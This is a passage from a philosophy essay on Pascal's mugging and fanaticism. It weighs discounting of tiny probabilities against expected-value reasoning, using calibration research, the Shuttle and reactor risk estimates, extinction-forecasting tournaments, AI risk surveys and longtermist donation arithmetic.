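The devil's tickets are the exception, since fanatics have no trouble accepting every swap. Barrett answers that a vague threshold would explain why every swap looks attractive. But a discounter would still trade until the ticket was very unlikely to work, whether the threshold was vague or sharp.

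Barrett's response to the separability problem is more original. He argues that separability seemed right because things we cannot affect should not influence our choices. We can respect that idea by comparing only the differences that our options make. If we cannot affect the distant galaxy, we should compare H and T by themselves, and they are equally good. Barrett therefore favours ignoring tiny chances of making a large difference.

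Barrett admits that this sometimes means choosing a stochastically dominated option. In the earlier example of the planet with up to ten inhabitants, someone with a threshold above 10% would choose the one sure life, although the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total. If you care about how many happy lives there are, it is hard to see why you should accept worse odds of getting more of them. Barrett recognizes that some people will find this unacceptable and prefer tail discounting, which satisfies stochastic dominance but lets distant events affect the choice.

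Barrett considers the fanatic's money pump worse than the discounter's because it can take any amount of money. But it requires a game with infinitely many prizes, while the discounter's requires two boxes and three possible results. Fanatics can also keep the sure-thing principle, and separability for finite gambles, where discounters who accept stochastic dominance cannot. So although Barrett shows that consistency does not force anyone to be a fanatic, he does not show that the two sides are equally consistent.

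### A small credence in fanaticism

As Harsanyi's theorem showed, people who maximize expected utility across theories may have to act on fanaticism even if they give it very little weight. Suppose your utility function gives 99% of the weight to a theory on which n happy lives are worth 100n/(n + 100), and 1% to a fanatical theory on which they are worth n. The theories almost agree about the value of the first life. At odds of one in a quadrillion, a convinced fanatic would give up one sure life for a prize of more than 10¹⁵ lives. You would need a prize of about 10¹⁷, so the mugger can still persuade you by promising a hundred times as many lives.

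To avoid this result, you have to reject one of the theorem's assumptions. One possibility is My Favourite Theory, which Gustafsson and Torpman defend. You follow the theory you find most credible, so a 1% credence in fanaticism has no effect. However, a theory with 51% of your credence would determine every choice, even if its rival gave you a far more serious reason to act. You might also have no preference between two options that your favourite theory ranks equally, even if every other theory favours the first.

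Others, such as Weatherson, doubt that there are any interesting rules for how our preferences should reflect uncertainty about value. If so, being unsure about fanaticism does not by itself give you a reason to act like a fanatic. A discounter can also refuse to maximize expected utility across theories, just as she refuses to maximize expected value within one. She would then need another way to combine the theories that also handles more ordinary moral disagreements sensibly.

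### What each view keeps

The table compares six views, assuming each ranks outcomes by how many happy lives they contain. "Partly" means the view satisfies the principle for finite gambles but not for some infinite ones.

| View | Stochastic dominance | Background Independence | Separability | Sure-thing principle | Reflection | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with no ceiling | Kept | Kept | Partly | Kept | Partly | Infinity obsession |
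| Ceiling and floor on the total | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept | Extreme caution near the ceiling |
| Separate limits for each region | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Loses Compensation |
| Tail discounting | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost | Simple money pumps |
| Discounting tiny chances of making a difference | Lost | Kept | Kept for what you cannot affect | Lost | Lost | Swaps that go in a circle |
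| Rejecting only dominated options | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost | Many options unranked |

The view that keeps the most principles also makes the strangest claim about value, so we can't settle the dispute by counting the principles each view keeps. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of these views.

Fanatics would gain most from an argument that principles of choice need only hold for gambles with finitely many possible prizes. Their violations of separability and reflection would then no longer count against them, while discounters would still have to explain the two boxes. It is currently unclear why a principle that is compelling for a billion possible prizes should stop applying when there are infinitely many.

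An independent reason to believe that value is limited would support a ceiling. The reason would have to apply to suffering as well as happiness, and it could not simply be that limits avoid the paradoxes. Discounters could answer the money pumps if they had a convincing defence of sticking to plans. The same defence would protect fanatics from Plus and Minus, but not from infinity obsession, which can arise in a single choice.

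## How well people judge very small probabilities

Real decisions require someone to estimate the probabilities, which are given in the puzzles about boxes, tickets and distant galaxies. Bostrom's Pascal handed over his wallet because he was willing to state a probability of "one in 10 quadrillion". It matters whether a person who states a number like that, or even one in a million, means anything more precise than "very unlikely".

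### Certain and wrong

In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) gave people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two causes of death is more common in the United States. Participants picked an answer and stated the odds that it was right. Odds of 100 to 1 imply being right about 99% of the time, but participants who gave those odds were right only about 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. At a million to 1, they were wrong roughly 100,000 times as often as their odds implied. They were also willing to bet money on their answers.

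Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service do much better, showing little or no overconfidence, according to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook by the psychologist Scott Plous. They all get regular feedback. A forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred days she knows whether it rains on about 10% of the days she gives that chance, but nobody gets this kind of feedback on one-in-a-million events.

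In the 1977 experiments, people underestimated the small chance that they were wrong. If experts who give a disaster a one-in-a-million chance make the same mistake, we should usually raise their figure, as Ord and colleagues recommend for safety arguments. This is a problem for people who ignore probabilities below a threshold, because some of the risks they ignore will really be above it.

The experiments help the mugger's case much less, because each question had only two answers and the wrong one was often believable, while the mugger's story competes with countless others that are just as strange. The experiments show that people do badly when they have to rely on a feeling of certainty, but people can state tiny probabilities accurately when they can count the alternatives. For example, if you say of each ticket in a ten-million-ticket lottery that it will lose, you will be wrong only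 once in ten million times, without any training.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but give it too much weight when someone asks them to think about it.

The second error is familiar from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of 72 participants, 72% preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, although the expected values are equal. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. These are the preferences of people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to choices of this kind. It gives the weight w that a typical person puts on a gain with probability p:

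w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

A 1 in 1,000 chance gets a weight of about 0.014, which is 14 times the weight it has in an expected value calculation. If we extended the curve to Pascal's 1 in 10¹⁶, the weight would be almost two million times too large. But the curve is based on choices involving probabilities between 1% and 99%, and Kahneman and Tversky thought that people treat much smaller ones erratically.

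Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared 50 students who read a description of each gamble with 50 who learned about it by pressing buttons and seeing what came up. One choice was between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32. Of those who read the description, 48% took the gamble. Of those who learned by sampling, only 20% did. A typical student sampled about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button, and the chance of never seeing a 10% prize in seven draws is

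0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

Many of the students therefore had no reason to think the prize existed. Practically everyone spends their whole life in the same position with regard to a one-in-a-million event.

Wilkinson suspects that we refuse to pay the mugger because we neglect small probabilities. These experiments make that explanation less convincing. Pascal learns about the Seventh Dimension from the mugger's description rather than from repeated experience. The mugger describes his reward in detail and asks for a number, and people tend to give long shots too much weight under those conditions. If Pascal is biased, the bias may be pushing him towards paying.

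### The Space Shuttle and the reactors

A few organisations have published small probabilities for events that later happened. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up during its launch in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a Shuttle was to be lost on a flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

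The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about one in a million |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |

If every flight carried the same risk, the record favours the engineers' estimate over the managers' by more than 400,000 to 1. This comparison is slightly unfair to the managers, because Feynman would not have asked for their figure if Challenger had survived. The 110 flights after Challenger, which included one loss, still favour the engineers by about 600 to 1. The engineers were too optimistic about the early flights, for which NASA's later analysis put the risk at roughly 1 in 10.

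The managers had better evidence available. About 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuelled rockets had failed, and hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights. Feynman complained that officials took the safe return of those flights as proof that the seals were good enough.

Nuclear engineers did better with a more careful method. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used fault trees, which trace the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could lead to an accident and multiply their probabilities. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, so at that rate we would expect 0.7 meltdowns. There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima,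 which melted five cores in total, three of them at Fukushima. The estimate was too low by a factor of four if we count accidents and seven if we count cores.

Even that comparison may be too harsh, because the study covered two American designs and Chernobyl used a Soviet one. With so few accidents, we can't tell whether the estimate was wrong for the reactors it was meant for. But Fukushima exposed a common weakness of such calculations. Multiplying the failure rates of backup systems is valid only if the systems fail independently, and one tsunami disabled most of them at once.

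Both official figures were below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so anyone who trusted them and applied the threshold to each flight or reactor-year separately would have ignored both dangers. But the estimates were about machines that people could inspect, which isn't true of the mugger's story, and a sceptic could have found reasons to raise the estimates before anything went wrong.

### A tournament about the end of the world

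There is no record to inspect for human extinction. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out what informed people believed about it and whether argument would change their minds. It recruited 80 experts on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The participants exchanged arguments, and the organisers paid them for accuracy and for persuading others.

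| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already think, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

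Some participants gave more practical explanations, saying that replies to their arguments often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common.

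Estimates differ on which risks are larger, as well as on the overall level of risk. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times more likely to cause extinction than an engineered pathogen. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens at about 30 times that from nuclear war. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal. A donor who multiplies such figures by the size of the future will choose a different cause depending on whose figures they use.

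The Institute published the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), which scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taken individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts.

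Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so the scores don't support either the 6% or the 1% estimate for extinction. They are also weak evidence of how well people judge rare events, since the "no change" rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned improbable events that did not happen.

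These forecasts are far higher than the probability Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping his promise. If 1% is right, no proposed threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude extinction, and someone who sets a fairly low limit on how valuable an outcome can be would still want to prevent it. The case for treating a donation to prevent extinction as a bet on a very small probability depends on how little one donor can change the risk, which the tournament did not measure.

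### Five percent or one in 15 million

The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they were asked for a percentage. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%.

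Imagine a project that would remove a hundredth of whatever risk of extinction there is. With eight billion people alive, the first answer values it at

0.05 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 4 million lives

and the second at about five lives. No plausible disagreement about decision theory has such a large effect on what the project is worth.

The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples at once. People who see percentages may stick to numbers between 1 and 99, while people who have just read about lightning and presidents may look for something even rarer. A reader of the Institute's announcement suggested separating these effects by showing one group the rare examples as percentages and another group common examples as odds.

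The experts and superforecasters answered in percentages, and it is unclear how much their answers would have changed in another format. An Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because the experts had mostly already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a shift of three orders of magnitude instead of six would transform the estimates.

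*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is larger than a 1 in 500 chance, because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests that for probabilities below 1%, counts out of a fixed number of people may work better than percentages with decimals. The answer scale also affects the probabilities people report. Fewer people answered exactly 0%, 50% or 100% when researchers let them mark a point on a line from 0% to 100%, with or without a magnifier, than when they had to write in a number.

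This supports Rethink Priorities' case for rounding down, at least when the number doesn't come from a calculation. But rounding to zero assumes that the lower answer is nearer the truth, and the survey gives no reason to prefer one in 15 million to 5%. The survey results fit better with an imprecise credence that covers both answers, though a range that wide would not settle most decisions.

Some advocates of precaution draw the opposite lesson. As Morris explains, they argue that if forecasters cannot tell a 0.001% risk of catastrophe from a 0.000001% risk, we should treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger. One commenter objected that people probably overstate such small risks more often than they understate them, because they rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001% and so may say 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. If so, treating the smaller figure as the larger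 would usually make the estimate worse. But the 1977 experiments suggest that understatement is common when people feel certain, so the direction of the error may depend on how the question comes up.

### Three million forecasts

For probabilities in the ordinary range, we can test whether precise numbers carry information. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which polls experts on the risk of mass killings, cites evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a four-year tournament in forecasting world politics. Rounding the tournament's forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate, so the precise numbers contained information that the categories lost.

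Checking a claim of one in a million in the same way would take an enormous number of forecasts. Suppose someone assigns that probability to N independent events, and none of them happens. If the true chance were p each time, the probability of seeing no events would be (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN). To be 95% confident that p is no higher than one in a million, we need this to be below 5%, which means

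N ≈ 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000

That only sets an upper limit. To estimate the true rate to within about 50%, we would need to see some 16 events.

| Stated probability | Forecasts with no events needed to set it as an upper limit | Forecasts needed to expect 16 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 16 million |
| Pascal's 1 in 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

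Making three million forecasts at one a day would take more than 8,000 years. Asking more people does not help, because a thousand forecasts of the same war all depend on one outcome. Finding out that a tiny probability is much too low is easier, since one or two events can be enough, as with the Shuttle.

Ordinary scoring gives forecasters almost no reason to try. The Brier score, a standard measure, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is one in a million, someone who says 1 in 1,000 does worse on average by only

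(0.001 − 0.000001)² ≈ 0.000001

Even if each point were worth $1,000, being wrong by a factor of a thousand would cost about a tenth of a cent.

Skill at forecasting more common events may not carry over to rare ones either. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better judgments, so it needed questions that resolve quickly. They think it is unclear how much its methods improve forecasts of rare and momentous events. Statistical models can also forecast extremes poorly, even with plenty of data. The best current models of British wind speeds give poorly calibrated forecasts of extreme winds, and retraining them to improve those forecasts makes their forecasts of ordinary winds worse.

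### Indirect checks

The simplest way to catch bad estimates is to check whether a person's answers contradict each other. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from all pandemics at one in a million, and from natural and engineered pandemics at one in a million each, has made a mistake that can be seen without waiting for any future event. A commenter on Morris's post suggested showing forecasters what their answers imply and letting them revise. Consistency is a weak test, however, because all the answers can be a thousand times too high and still agree.

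Researchers can also check people's judgments by asking for comparisons. People who cannot say whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion may know that it is smaller than the risk of being struck by lightning. Morris mentions this as a method the Institute could try. The Institute also planned to test forecasters on simulated worlds, where researchers can work out the true probability or run the simulation millions of times. These tests could show whether anyone can reliably distinguish very small probabilities. But forecasters can assume that the designers of a simulated world built it according to some set of rules, while much of our uncertainty about the mugger is about what the rules are.

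In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for questions that may never resolve. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In the 2022 tournament, those who were best at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. That may be a sign of good judgment, but it may also mean that they knew the majority opinion, which could be wrong.

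In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about rare changes over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve some long-range forecasts of rare events, but these events were far more common than one in a million, and the forecasters knew of earlier cases.

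Engineers can also test the parts of an estimate. They cannot watch one reactor for 20,000 years, but they can record how often its pumps and valves fail, and near misses can reveal a problem before a disaster does. Someone might have used such evidence to correct the Shuttle managers before 1986. This is a good reason to take a calculated figure of one in a million more seriously than one that somebody merely felt was about right. Pascal's figure is of the second kind, because he cannot test any part of the claim about the Seventh Dimension.

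## Which real decisions resemble a mugging

Many people have to decide whether to vote, or whether to give money to prevent human extinction. Like the mugging, these choices combine small probabilities with large stakes. Whether the puzzle applies to them depends on which probability we look at, how small it is and what supports it.

### The danger and the difference you make

Someone who donates to prevent a catastrophe should distinguish the probability that the catastrophe happens from the probability that the donation changes whether it happens. The first might be 10% when the second is one in a billion. Critics who compare such donations to a mugging often mean the second probability, while defenders reply by citing the first.

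The second number is the net change your act makes to the probability of the catastrophe. Tarsney points out that if history is very sensitive to small changes, every choice you make might have a substantial chance of causing extinction and an almost equal chance of preventing it. The net change is the difference between those two chances.

The table below gives both numbers for several cases. The underlying chance is the probability of the danger itself or, in the last two cases, of the conditions the promised reward depends on. The asteroid row and the lower AI figures come from *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023).

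| Decision | What is at stake | Underlying chance | Change your act makes | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a seat belt on a ten-mile drive | One life | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 20 million | Accident records |
| Voting in an election with 10 million voters | Who governs the country | Often near 1 in 2 | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million | Models of elections |
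| Giving $10,000 to detect asteroids | Human extinction | 1 in 15 billion this century | 1 in 33,000 trillion (3 × 10⁻¹⁷) | Telescope surveys and cost estimates |
| Giving $10,000 to make AI safer | Extinction or something as bad | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million | Expert opinion and a guess about what money achieves |
| Funding positronium research (Dyson's Wager) | Endless blissful lives | No estimate | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ in one version | Stipulated in the example |
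| Paying Bostrom's mugger | 10¹⁸ happy days | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁶ | Pascal's guess |

The seat belt figures are rough estimates, based on the assumptions that there is about one death per 100 million miles driven, as on American roads, and that a belt halves the risk.

The donation to detect asteroids has a smaller chance of making a difference than paying the mugger. Astronomers put the chance that an undiscovered asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next 100 years at 1 in 150 million, and such an impact might have a 1% chance of ending humanity. Finding all the remaining ones would cost up to $1.2 billion, and Kosonen assumes that this would cut the risk of extinction from asteroids by 5%. The donor's share is therefore

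(1 ÷ 15 billion) × 0.05 × ($10,000 ÷ $1.2 billion) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷

Earlier searches achieved more for the money. By one estimate, every $100 NASA spent on its Spaceguard Survey reduced the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 2,000 trillion. That is also the threshold below which Monton ignores probabilities. Yet few people would say NASA had fallen for a mugging, so a tiny probability is not enough to make a decision resemble one.

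### One in a million is an ordinary risk

*If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (Wiblin, 2012) compares working to prevent extinction with voting and campaigning. People rarely object to voting or campaigning on the grounds that one person is very unlikely to change the result.

Aviation is another example. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes as a result. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and agree before each take-off what they will do if it happens. Any one briefing is very unlikely to prevent a crash, but passengers would be right to complain if a pilot skipped it.

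Voting also shows why a fixed threshold gives odd results. In an election with n voters, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is roughly k/n, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. Suppose k is 1 and the better government would be worth $100 to each of n people. The expected benefit of voting is then

(1 ÷ n) × $100 × n = $100

The number of voters cancels out, so if voting is worthwhile in a country of a million people, it is just as worthwhile in one of a billion. Someone who ignored probabilities below one in 10 million would have to vote in the small country and stay at home in the large one.

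These examples show that a one-in-a-million chance can be a good reason to act, but not that a chance of 10⁻⁶⁰ can be. Aviation also differs from extinction in an important way, because airlines operate millions of flights every year and we can count the lives their precautions save, whereas nobody can compare many worlds that tried to prevent extinction with many that didn't. But if we think an airline spends too much on safety, we normally argue that the benefit is too small for the cost, not that one-in-a-million risks never matter. The same standard seems fair for work on extinction.

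### The risk from AI and one donor's share of it

Writers on this subject often use the risk from artificial intelligence as an example, but recent estimates of that risk are far higher than the mugger's odds. In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts released a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. The median had been 5% a year earlier.

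Only about 10% of the researchers invited to take part in the December 2024 survey responded. The researchers who ran it think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Some of those people are at least as worried as the respondents. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance by 2100 at only 0.38%.

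These numbers are credences that aren't based on any record of past cases. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her objection is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the probability is tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

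The effect of one donation is much smaller. Kosonen deliberately starts from a low estimate, a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next 100 years. She then assumes that spending $1 billion on safety would reduce that risk by 1% of its size. A donor who gives $10,000 therefore reduces the probability of catastrophe by

0.001 × 0.01 × ($10,000 ÷ $1 billion) = 10⁻¹⁰

or 1 in 10 billion. If we use the survey's median of 10% instead, the result is 1 in 100 million.

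The 1% is the least certain input, because nobody has observed how much a billion dollars changes the probability of such a catastrophe. If the true figure were 0.001%, the donation would be a thousandth as effective. It might even do harm, as in DiGiovanni's example of safety research that makes companies complacent. A donor can therefore be confident that the danger is serious and still have very little idea how much their money reduces it.

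### Discounting and the far future

Longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions, the expected value of our acts depends mainly on their effects on the far future. If it relies on tiny probabilities of vast benefits, as it may seem to, someone who ignores tiny probabilities could reject it. Kosonen considers three arguments for rejecting it on these grounds and thinks none succeeds.

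Kosonen answers the argument that extinction is too improbable to count by citing Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a century, which no sensible threshold would exclude. She also points out that tail discounting, which cuts off the best and worst outcomes, might give full weight to extinction even if it were very unlikely. Extinction lies in the middle of the range of outcomes if there is a reasonable chance that the future will contain more suffering than happiness and a reasonable chance that it will go well.

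Another argument is that the future is not large enough once we ignore unlikely possibilities such as settling other planets. To test this, Kosonen compares three ways of spending $10,000 with giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would save about 2.5 lives. She assumes a steady population of 11 billion and lifespans of 80 years.

| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in the risk of extinction | Future lives needed to beat bednets | How long humanity must be expected to last |
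|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | About 600 million years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | About 900,000 years |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | About 265 years |

The case for AI safety therefore doesn't depend on humanity settling the galaxy. An expected lifespan of 265 years corresponds to a 0.38% risk of extinction per year, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century is only about 0.18% per year. The case for asteroid detection is much weaker, because it requires humanity to last for most of the time the Earth remains habitable.

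A high level of risk also makes the future shorter, which reduces the value of preventing any one disaster. Kosonen discusses a simple model of this effect, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, and reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v. Even removing the whole of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century, or about 14 billion lives. With r at 1 in 6, the AI donation reduces the total risk by a fraction of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is worth

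6 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 14 billion ≈ 8 lives

This is only about three times better than bednets. To conclude that the donation is worth vastly more, we would have to assume that humanity is in a dangerous period and that the risk will later fall and stay low. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this assumption is probably false.

### One person's chance or everyone's

The last of the three arguments is harder to answer. Even if the risk is large and the future is long, a 1 in 10 billion chance of making a difference may be too small to count. The donor can divide the possibilities into three: the catastrophe happens whatever she does, it never happens whatever she does, or her donation determines whether it happens. If she ignores the third because it is so improbable, her money seems to achieve nothing, and she should buy bednets.

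Kosonen replies with an example in which an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Many people each control a defence system that has a tiny chance of stopping it, and using the system requires a small sacrifice. If enough of them try, one will almost certainly succeed. But if each person ignores their own tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. Discounters can avoid this result by considering the group's chance of making a difference instead of the individual's. On Kosonen's cautious figures, the contributors to a $1 billion AI safety effort together reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000. Condorcet would count a probability that large, but Buffon would not. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the reduction is 1 in 1,000, and both would count it.

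Considering the group's chance of winning instead of each person's doesn't strengthen the case for paying the mugger, because the people who pay him either all win or all lose. The chances in the asteroid example are independent, so they add up.

It is less clear why a donor should care about the group's chance. A reader of an online summary of Kosonen's paper objected that a person who wants the best consequences should compare the options available to her, and she cannot choose what other people do. Kosonen suggests several answers. The donor might follow the rule that would have the best results if people generally accepted it. Or she might treat her own decision to give as evidence that similar people will give too. This second answer works only if the others do resemble her.

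We also have to decide who belongs to the group. If it includes only people alive today, each generation may ignore chances that would add up to something substantial across generations. If it includes everyone who will ever face a similar choice, perhaps even on other planets, what you should do depends on how many strangers face a similar asteroid threat. And if the group is large enough, hardly any independent chances would be small enough to ignore.

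Kosonen thinks the case for longtermism holds either way. If we should count the group's chance, the donor has a reason to give. If we should not, discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid, and we should reject it. A determined discounter could accept such disasters, but that is a serious problem for someone who adopted the view to avoid absurd results, since almost everyone would agree that the people in the example should try to stop the asteroid.

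### Where the charge of fanaticism still applies

Some appeals to the far future still resemble a mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour's mugger tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery that makes a certain ale is also working on a vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so the descendant should buy him a pint. The mugger adds that even if he leaves, the future of humanity will go on mugging the descendant every waking moment. Someone who maximizes expected value must always ask which of their actions is least likely to lead to extinction.

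Pascal can answer the request for a pint by comparing it with a donation to AI safety. At the rate in Kosonen's example, giving £2 to AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by roughly 1 in 40 trillion, so he should buy the pint only if it is more likely than that to save humanity. But this doesn't resolve Balfour's larger complaint, because if the future is valuable enough, Pascal must still give up every pleasure that even slightly harms humanity's prospects.

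Tarsney gives a more extreme example, based on figures from Bostrom. A civilization spread across the stars might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives in digital form. If we give that estimate a 1% chance of being right, then reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻³⁰ is worth

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻³⁰ = 10²⁰ lives

By this calculation, we should let every person now alive die if that would raise the probability of that future by 10⁻³⁰. Tarsney expects people who dislike fanaticism to find this as hard to accept as the thought experiments. Pointing out that the risk of extinction may be 10% doesn't make this conclusion easier to accept.

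The small probability may also concern the size of the future rather than the risk of extinction. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) tests whether we can predict the far future well enough to support longtermism. He finds that on some plausible views about the world, the utilitarian case depends very heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. So a donor should check which version of the argument persuades her. Her decision to give to AI safety is not fanatical in this way if she would still give on the assumption that humanity will last another 300 years, but it may well be if she would give only because of the 10⁵² lives.

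### The mugger and the snowfall

Many people feel that a mugging differs from other long shots even when the numbers are the same. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger*, tries to explain why with two cases. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for your pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but he would refuse the first and accept the second.

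His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles would be surprising but would fit what we believe about the world, while a working spell would force us to discard our best understanding of it. He first considers letting people ignore any possibility that is far enough from their picture of the world, but this fails when they are unsure which picture is right. Suppose that turning on a device would destroy the world if one theory of physics is true and do nothing if its rival is true, and you give each theory a 50% chance. Averaged over the two theories, the disaster may seem remote enough to ignore, but you obviously shouldn't turn the device on.

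He therefore returns to probability. He calls a possibility outlandish if it could happen only under theories of the world that together receive a tiny share of your credence, and says you may ignore such possibilities. The mugger then gains nothing by raising his offer, because the larger offer still depends on theories you already ignore.

This rule fits most of the cases in the table. Asteroid impacts and decisive votes are rare events in a world we understand, so we should count them. The rule lets us ignore the mugger and probably Dyson's Wager. But it is still a threshold, applied to theories instead of outcomes, and it could lead us to ignore a real danger. If physicists gave a one-in-a-million chance to a theory that implies an experiment would destroy the Earth, the rule might allow them to run it.

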